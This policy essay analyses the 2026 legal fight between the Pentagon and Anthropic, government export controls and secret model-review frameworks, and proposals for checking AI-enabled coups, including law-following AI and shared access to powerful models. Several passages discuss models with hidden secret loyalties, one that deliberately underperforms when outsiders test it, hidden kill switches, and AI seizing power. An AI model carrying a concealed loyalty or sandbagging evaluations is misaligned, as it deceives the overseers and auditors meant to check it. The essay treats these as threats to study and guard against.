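American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, with both limits in force. The Pentagon seemed content with this, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

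That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

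Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Two labels under two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different statutes. Each court ruled on a different label, so the D.C. Circuit appeals court did not overturn Lin's ruling.

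| | Lin, in California | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| What the court reviewed | The label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the orders of 27 February | The label under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
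| Decision | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for protected speech | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Warning to Anthropic | It should have come first | It could come afterwards |

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers admitted had no statutory basis. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

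The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception in this law because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, an honest restriction that the government dislikes would not count as manipulation.

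The courts disagreed more directly about why the government acted. The majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei made the case again in his January essay, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin relied on a memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

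This disagreement matters to anyone who publishes warnings, because Amodei's essay did no harm if the majority is right and only the refusal hurt Anthropic, whereas if Lin is right, publicity led the Pentagon to punish the company after negotiations failed. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic could have lost its military work because of the refusal and faced a harsher response because of its public criticism.

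For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on. Other federal agencies can use Claude, and military contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The export-control order against Anthropic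 in June 2026 was a separate measure, which the next section covers.)

### What each side argued

The Pentagon's first argument was that commanders must know their systems will work. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He became more worried after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company whenever they needed an exception to a limit, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

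The government's lawyers stopped relying on part of this argument after Anthropic showed in court that it cannot alter a model, switch it off or see how the military uses it once the model is running on Pentagon systems. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

A stronger version of the argument remained, and it concerned future models. Anthropic trains every new model, and the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that remain "trapped in amber". A supplier could build its own preferences into the next model, and the Pentagon's tests might miss them. Researchers who study secret loyalties worry about much the same thing. But this risk applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models.

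The Pentagon's second argument was about elected authority. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The appeals court's majority agreed that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

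Anthropic made one argument about reliability and another about rights. It said its testing had shown that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also said that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. As models improve, the reliability argument will weaken, but the rights argument will become stronger because more capable models can be used to monitor more people.

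Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer makes the accusation that Anthropic sought a veto hard to defend, because a company with a veto could have stopped an operation, not just declined to sell.

### Did the limits weaken the military?

No public evidence shows that either limit prevented the military from carrying out an operation. The majority noted, however, that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. The one incident Lin describes in detail took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

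The limits also did not keep Claude out of the war with Iran. American strikes began within a day of the blacklisting, and Claude reportedly helped analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*. On 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

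The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei in February that it had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. According to Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, OpenAI already held a similar $200 million contract. It announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The most visible disruption to the military came from replacing Claude, which the limits did not require. The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove it, which suggests they were using it widely.

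This is some evidence that narrow limits have little downside. But the test is weak, because the Pentagon may not have wanted to do anything that the limits ruled out. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast raised this possibility, noting that officials denied carrying out mass surveillance of Americans or wanting to. If so, the limits would have no downside until that changed. Outsiders also cannot see what the military asked Claude to do in classified work, or whether the replacements do it as well.

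### Did refusing leave fewer limits in place?

Anthropic's two limits covered only its own models, so they stop applying at the Pentagon when it stops using Claude. It is unclear whether other suppliers' contracts contain similar limits. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business while a rival gained more of it.

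But accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have preserved the limits either. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove them in autumn 2025, and Hegseth's January memo, issued weeks before the public break, applied the same policy to every supplier. Crowell reads Trump's June memorandum as continuing that policy. Anthropic's refusal did not create the policy, though it may have hardened it.

The reaction probably did more damage by frightening other companies. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

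This fear matters because a plotter refused by one company can turn to another. As an invented example, suppose five companies could each supply what a plotter needs, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 33 per cent. If punishing one company lowered each company's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that all five refuse would fall to about 3 per cent.

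The dispute also drew support for the limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In June, Senator Kelly proposed protecting human authority over lethal force, though it is not clear that the dispute prompted this. If Lin's judgment stands, it will also give companies some protection against a government-wide ban imposed because they criticised the government.

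Other companies could therefore draw either lesson. Anthropic had feared losing billions of dollars in 2026. The government's lawyers replied that its revenue had grown that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures in late March. Trump and Hegseth were also openly hostile to Anthropic's politics, so the case is weak evidence of how another government would treat a company that refused more quietly.

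### Should a company set the limits?

A company's contract is a poor defence against a self-coup. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the two limits, let alone enforce them. A president staging a self-coup could break the contract or buy from a supplier that set no limits.

Giving the company technical control would make the limits stronger, but a chief executive who could switch off the army's AI would have power over an elected government, and could use that power for much worse purposes than protecting citizens from surveillance. The Pentagon was right to reject that arrangement in principle, although Anthropic did not have such control.

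The argument from elected authority also has a weakness, because a contract for "all lawful uses" protects the constitution only as well as the law does. Pentagon officials would usually be the first to decide what is lawful, and the law has gaps, such as the one Davidson sees on military robots. In a self-coup, the president and the defence secretary could be the people who need restraining, so leaving the balance to them would offer no protection.

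Congress has a better claim than either side to set these limits, because its members are elected and its laws can bind every supplier. The UnPopulist argues that Anthropic was doing Congress's job for it. Until Congress acts, a company can reasonably refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and the government can reasonably buy elsewhere. Lin's judgment allows both, but she did not decide whether a company's choice of limits is itself protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

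The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage companies from training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which is a more useful safeguard than a contract. The majority held that a company that shapes its product's behaviour can be a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good. A company whose model mistakenly refused a lawful order might therefore be labelled a supply chain risk, even though the Pentagon asks only for lawful uses. Congress could make this less likely by requiring every military supplier to train its models to refuse illegal orders, and by protecting suppliers that do.

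## Do safeguards against one group empower another?

AI companies and governments could each attempt a coup, and each can help prevent one by the other. A company can refuse to build what a president needs for a self-coup, and a government can stop executives who try to seize power. Weakening either one weakens a check on the other, so a safeguard against one may only shift the danger to the other, as Hadshar told 80,000 Hours.

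A safeguard that weakens one group but empowers another can lower or raise the total risk of a power seizure. Suppose that, without oversight, company executives and government officials each have a 3 per cent chance of seizing power, and only one group can succeed. The total risk is then 6 per cent. Government oversight of the companies cuts the executives' chance to 1 per cent, but it gives officials new powers over AI that raise their own chance to 4 per cent. The total falls to 5 per cent, so the oversight is worth having. If the officials' chance had risen to 6 per cent instead, the total would have grown to 7 per cent.

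These totals weight both outcomes equally, but people disagree about which is worse. Hadshar says some people would definitely prefer Google as dictator of the world, and others the US government. She thinks the first group has in mind how inefficient and badly motivated governments can be, while the second has in mind representation and the stronger checks on government. The table adds a harm score for each view, counting whichever kind of takeover is worse on that view three times.

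| Policy | Company takeover | Government takeover | Total chance | Harm if government rule is worse | Harm if company rule is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 3% | 3% | 6% | 12 | 12 |
| Oversight with firm limits on officials | 1% | 4% | 5% | 13 | 7 |
| Oversight that officials can easily abuse | 1% | 6% | 7% | 19 | 9 |

Two people could agree on how likely each kind of takeover is and still disagree about whether to adopt government oversight of AI companies. Someone who fears government rule far more than company rule would reject oversight even if it lowered the total chance of a takeover, and someone with the opposite fear would accept it even if it raised that chance. Both would prefer oversight with firm limits on officials to oversight without them.

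### Government oversight of AI companies

Officials who can block a model's release have leverage over the company that built it, because the company may have spent billions of dollars on the model and earns nothing from it until release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration in this position can extract concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what the model tells people. A company that fears a month's delay may offer concessions before any official asks.

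The reply is that officials get this leverage mostly from discretion. If a law lists the tests a model must pass and sets a deadline for them, a company that passes can release its model whether or not the president likes its chief executive. Officials have far more leverage if they can block any model without giving reasons. Inspections alone give them knowledge they could misuse about what a company's systems can do, but no direct way to threaten its revenue.

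AI changes so quickly that tests written into law may soon be out of date. A regulator will so ask for freedom to change the tests, and perhaps for exemptions from the slow procedures that normally govern new rules. Those procedures are also how the public and the courts find out what a regulator is doing.

### How a voluntary review turned into something like a licence

Much of this argument took place in the United States over a few weeks in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to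 "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. Under the order, none of this could be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

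The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published neither the directive nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check who was right.

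The directive's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

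Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored both models to their usual users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that by then the company had promised to give federal authorities future models before release and to set up research teams to address the government's concerns. Early access had been voluntary under the order, and Anthropic committed to it after losing its best products for almost three weeks. The change was partial, since government testers had already examined Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now had to consider that officials might switch its models off again.

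During the same weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the launch was limited to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in July.

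### Was it licensing?

Critics on the right and left reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that no single step created a licence but that together the steps amount to one, because OpenAI had already seen what happened to Anthropic when the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

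That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Officials and companies had been worried about hacking since Mythos appeared in April, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to launch cautiously. Anthropic's position was also unusual because of its earlier fight with the Pentagon over the supply chain label.

The secrecy is easier to judge than the motives. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement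 in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Without published rules, favouritism would be very hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that treats the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or that holds back one company's model while a competitor that the president's family has invested in releases its own. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

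The system may also have strengthened officials and the largest companies together. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading firms have good reason to join a voluntary scheme like this one, because they help write its rules and can use the state's authority to keep competitors out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that big companies had read the framework, while most open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, had not seen it. In the invented example, oversight made the executives less dangerous, but if officials and favoured executives become allies, both groups could become more dangerous.

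Reformers disagree about whether to make the review compulsory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a sound basis for regulation but objects that companies can opt out. The Chokepoint State article warns that a compulsory version would further entrench insiders' advantages. Compulsory review would give officials more discretion than they have now if companies had to satisfy a secret framework, but less if companies had to submit models to published tests and had a right of appeal.

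This system was a response to fears about hacking, not to research on AI-enabled coups. It is still a warning to the field, because a campaign for government oversight of AI companies could produce a similar system. A worried public may accept the government's power to block models long before legislators agree on how to limit it.

### Audits for secret loyalties

An audit could stop an executive from planting a secret loyalty in systems the company sells to an army. Hadshar points out that it could also remove a defence against a self-coup. A well-meaning company might hide a way to deactivate its systems in case a president tried to use them to seize power, and auditors who found it would make the company remove it.

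That defence is probably not worth saving. Auditors cannot tell a benevolent switch from a malicious one, because the difference lies in the intentions of whoever controls it, and control can pass to a new chief executive or a thief. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a self-coup and the switch has an even chance of stopping it. The switch then removes 1 percentage point of risk, so it does more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to seize power is above 1 per cent. A secret switch also cannot deter a president who does not know about it.

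A company can get most of the benefit openly by training its models to refuse certain orders, publishing a list of those orders, and letting auditors confirm that the models refuse them and have no hidden loyalties. These refusals would deter plotters without giving the company private control over the system.

This answer works only if the government will buy systems with open limits, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it may not. If a government bans open limits and audits for hidden ones, a company's only check on how the government uses its systems is refusing to sell.

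Auditors can also be too close to the government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the government's AI safety centre, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. This does not show that anyone interfered with a test, but an auditor who answers to the president might be reluctant to disclose that a system puts the president's wishes above the law. The legislature should receive the results directly, and audits should look for loyalty to a head of state as carefully as for loyalty to a company.

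### Does making AI obedient help tyrants?

Another objection applies to much of AI safety research. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them. If it succeeds, the systems will serve whoever can set those aims, including a dictator.

According to this argument, known as the alignment trap, safety research could help a tyrant by making AI more obedient. Human subordinates may refuse or misunderstand orders, leak plans and quarrel with each other, while perfectly obedient AI systems would do none of these things. More reliable AI is also easier to sell, so safety research may attract investment and speed up the development of powerful systems. Some people who accept the argument conclude that researchers should keep their safety methods private, as they might with ways to make AI more capable.

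One answer is that uncontrollable AI would not protect anybody from tyranny, because very capable systems with their own aims might take power and leave people no freer than under a human dictator. Keeping control methods secret would also fail to stop the most dangerous users from getting them. AI companies do much of this research, so their executives would still have the methods, while legislators and independent auditors might not.

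The objection does identify a real conflict, though. A method that makes an AI system follow any instruction from its operator reduces the danger of AI acting on its own but increases the danger from the operator. Other safety work has less of this problem. Research into detecting hidden loyalties, for example, mainly helps people checking a system that somebody else built. Even general methods for shaping an AI's behaviour leave open whom it should obey, since developers can use them to train a system to follow its commander in everything or only within the law.

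Tools that help people coordinate raise a similar difficulty, because Hadshar notes that plotters could use them to organise a coup and citizens could use them to resist it. Citizens probably gain more, since millions of people find it much harder to coordinate without such tools than a dozen plotters who can meet in a room.

### Checks that bind the government too

Each new watchdog seems to need another to watch it. Hadshar compares the problem to writing the US Constitution, whose framers had to keep balancing one power against another and at some point decide that the system was balanced enough. Such a system doesn't need a final, perfectly trustworthy watchdog if several imperfect ones can stop each other.

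Courts are the most obvious check on a power to block AI models. If one in five of the blocks officials proposed were abusive, and judges let through a tenth of those, one in fifty proposed blocks would be an abuse that took effect. But if judges deferred whenever officials mentioned national security, the figure would stay close to one in five. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the supply chain label suggests that such deference is a serious possibility.

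American law already has a model for requiring approval before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should include free speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable within days. Officials could still act immediately in an emergency, but the block would expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it.

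Two of the strongest critics of what happened in June accept government oversight in principle. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to override the decision.

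Congress would first have to know what the executive was doing. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes two bills that would help. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about any serious incident reported to it. Neither bill would accomplish much if the president's party controlled Congress and did not want to ask questions. Conner evidently expects this, since the article suggests that the next Congress hold hearings if the present one is afraid to.

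Hadshar also wants legislatures and courts to have very good AI systems, so that the executive is not the only branch with such help. The June order, by contrast, arranged early access to the most capable models for the executive and for partners it helped choose, but reserved none for Congress or the courts.

### Who decides what the law means?

Training AI systems to put the law above anyone's orders would restrain the government more directly. Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI proposed this as "law-following AI". It would not give company executives more power, since the systems would refuse their illegal orders too. Hadshar calls it a good, robust policy for government AI and doubts that it will happen unless people work specifically on it.

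Many orders are not plainly legal or illegal, so someone has to interpret the law for AI systems, and the executive would like to do this itself. Trump's June memorandum on military and intelligence AI requires systems to operate under "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The executive writes the policies and guidance, so if a system gives them the same weight as the law, a memo from a friendly lawyer would be enough for a president to get its help.

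If the developer interpreted the constitution, a company would gain that power and could train its models to follow an eccentric reading. If the AI system did, the result would depend on its own judgement, and thousands of copies could make the same mistake at once. Courts have the best claim because interpreting the law is already their job, but a coup may be over before they rule.

Suppose a president orders the government's AI systems to stop preparing for an election, and the justice department advises that emergency powers allow it. A system that treats official guidance as law would obey, while one that puts court rulings above guidance would wait for a judge. But if the second system stopped all work while it waited, nobody would print the ballots and the president would still get the delay. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a system does while the law is in dispute.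 In this case, the safer default is to continue the duties that applied before the dispute, which means preparing for the election.

A default like this could also be wrong. If an earthquake had destroyed half the polling stations, postponing the election might be lawful and sensible. The system could require approval from a second body that the president does not control, such as the leaders of both parties in the legislature, before accepting a postponement.

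Law-following AI could not prevent entrenchment by legal means, even if it interpreted the law perfectly. A ruling party with a large enough majority can change election rules, appoint sympathetic judges and widen emergency powers, and the AI would then carry out the new laws as faithfully as the old ones.

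## Does centralising or restricting powerful AI make coups easier?

Rules that keep dangerous AI away from outsiders can make a coup by insiders easier, but sharing it more widely to prevent a coup can help criminals. For example, a system that can break into military computers would help terrorists if anyone could use it, but if only one small group could use it, that group might use it against its own government.

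### Who should have access?

Forethought compares four arrangements for an AI ability that is too dangerous to sell like an ordinary product. The table sets out the trade-off.

| Who has access | Risk of a coup | Risk of misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, if nobody can get round the safeguards | Lowest |
| One actor | Very high | Low, unless the system leaks |
| Several trusted actors | Low, if they can check one another | Higher with each actor who might leak it |
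| Everyone | Low, because others can respond in kind | Highest |

Forethought strongly advises against giving only one actor access to powerful AI. Nobody can match a group that alone has superhuman skill at hacking or strategy. The group can also conceal its lead, for instance by having a secretly loyal model deliberately do badly when outsiders test it.

Blocking everyone from using a dangerous ability can be less safe than it looks, because the model still has the ability and only safeguards prevent people from using it. If a chief executive can order staff to remove those safeguards, the chief executive could become the only person with access.

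Public release would not make everyone equally powerful. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that rich people will be able to buy more computing power and turn their money into AI labour more efficiently. Someone who can run a million copies of a public model has a large advantage over someone who can run one.

Who should have access also depends on the AI capability. Forethought would share strategic advice widely. If it were too disruptive for general release, Forethought would still share it with all political parties and foreign governments. Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Auditors need the same AI research tools as the company they audit, or they may miss secret loyalties that those tools helped to hide. Forethought would not share weapons design capabilities widely, but wants several government bodies to oversee them.

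### Should there be only one Western project?

The most extreme form of centralisation would merge the leading Western companies' work on AGI into a single project with close ties to the American government. With no Western competitors, the project could spend longer on safety. Pooling the companies' chips might also increase the American lead over China, which would leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches humans and AI that far surpasses them. One organisation might also be easier to protect from spies than several.

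Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) finds each of these benefits less certain than it looks. China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American model, or slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could use up the time gained by pooling chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also struggle to announce a pause. Regulation could slow several companies without merging them, and competitors have a reason to expose faults in each other's systems.

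Forethought's report on coups raises three objections to a single project. First, secret loyalties would be harder to detect, because nobody outside the project would understand the latest ways of hiding them and the AI systems that carried out its internal audits might be disloyal too. Second, access to the best models would become more exclusive, because a project without competitors has little commercial reason to sell them. Third, the government and the army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every AI system they used.

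A merger would also weaken the checks companies and governments place on each other. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one president, who can work much more closely with one project than with several.

Opponents of a single AI project have compared it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. The comparison rests on the plausible claim that most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can object or refuse to help. The leaders of a project that could overpower everyone else would not need anyone's help, and their jobs would attract people who want power. Even if the leaders stayed benevolent, everyone else would be at their mercy. Having three projects would reduce this danger unless they colluded.

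Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Much depends on how likely AI is to seize power for itself. As an invented example, suppose a merger would cut that risk by a tenth but raise the risk of a human dictatorship by 2 percentage points. If the risk of AI seizing power is 8 per cent, the merger removes only 0.8 points and increases the overall danger, whereas at 50 per cent it removes 5 points and reduces it. Hadshar and Davidson estimate the risk of doom from misaligned AI at below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher.

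Some supporters think a merger is inevitable because training is becoming so expensive. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two projects. Governments can also get what they need through contracts.

If a merger happened anyway, the risk of a coup would depend heavily on how the project was designed. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. They would also require it to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought's report adds oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments. But rules like these are weaker than competition, under which a company loses customers if it stops selling its best models. A project without rivals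 would only be breaking a rule, and by then it may be stronger than whoever enforces it.

### The Intelsat model

Foreign partners might make such rules harder to ignore. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Hadshar recommend copying Intelsat, an organisation that several countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system. They think the usual comparisons for an AGI project, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, are poor matches because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial, not military or scientific. They see Intelsat as proof that countries can develop a strategically important technology together, and that the United States and its allies both gained from doing so.

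MacAskill developed the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the most advanced training elsewhere. Each member's votes would depend on its ownership share, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. Control over the chips and model weights would be spread out.

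The compromise is difficult because the United States is unlikely to join a project that others could control, but with 52 per cent of the votes, a president could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. Protection would have to come from requiring other members' consent for some decisions and from the location of the hardware. If every data centre were in Texas, a president could seize them and the partners could do little but protest, whereas a president would need Canada's and Europe's cooperation if the system could not run without chips located there.

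Like a national project, this design would be a monopoly, with no rival able to check its systems for secret loyalties. The partner countries would therefore need their own engineers inside the project, with full access to its code and training data.

### Project Glasswing

A single company can also restrict access without a merger, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

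In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. By then the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic would not name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the White House had opposed a plan to add 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

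The public waited two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, but Anthropic still restricts its newest Mythos models to users it has vetted. So after eight months the public has most of the Mythos models' general ability, but not their full hacking ability.

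The May online forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argued that Mythos made some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller group could now cause serious disruption during a political crisis. Glasswing reduced that danger by letting defenders repair flaws before attackers had similar models. But it also let one company decide which institutions to protect, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. The post predicted that plotters would pressure or infiltrate whichever company controlled the best model.

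One commenter replied that the danger grows the longer a company keeps such a model to itself. A secret way into a computer system loses its value once everyone can find it, so exclusive access to a model that finds such flaws is valuable enough to fight over. The commenter also asked what stopped a Glasswing member from hoarding or selling the flaws it found. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that partners will share information "to the extent they're able", which is much weaker than a duty to report every flaw. But the commenter doubted that hacking is often decisive, since capable young people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems.

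The size of the lead probably matters more than the length of the restriction. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, and each repaired flaw leaves plotters with less to exploit. If Anthropic had stopped at Mythos Preview, the danger of exclusive access would therefore have shrunk on its own. But it has released several stronger versions to vetted users, so the gap may persist even as competitors match Mythos Preview.

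Restricting access can also become standard practice. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes how a company might first give defenders a head start, then sell a model only to customers it trusts, and release it to everyone only once it is out of date. A government that likes the results may then turn the practice into a general rule. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use the best models are moving out of open politics and into national security. An April forum post, *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power shift*, predicted that the public would probably never again have the best AI of the day. One reader saw an advantage in this, because governments can regulate four companies more easily than billions of users. That is true, but a president can also control four companies more easily.

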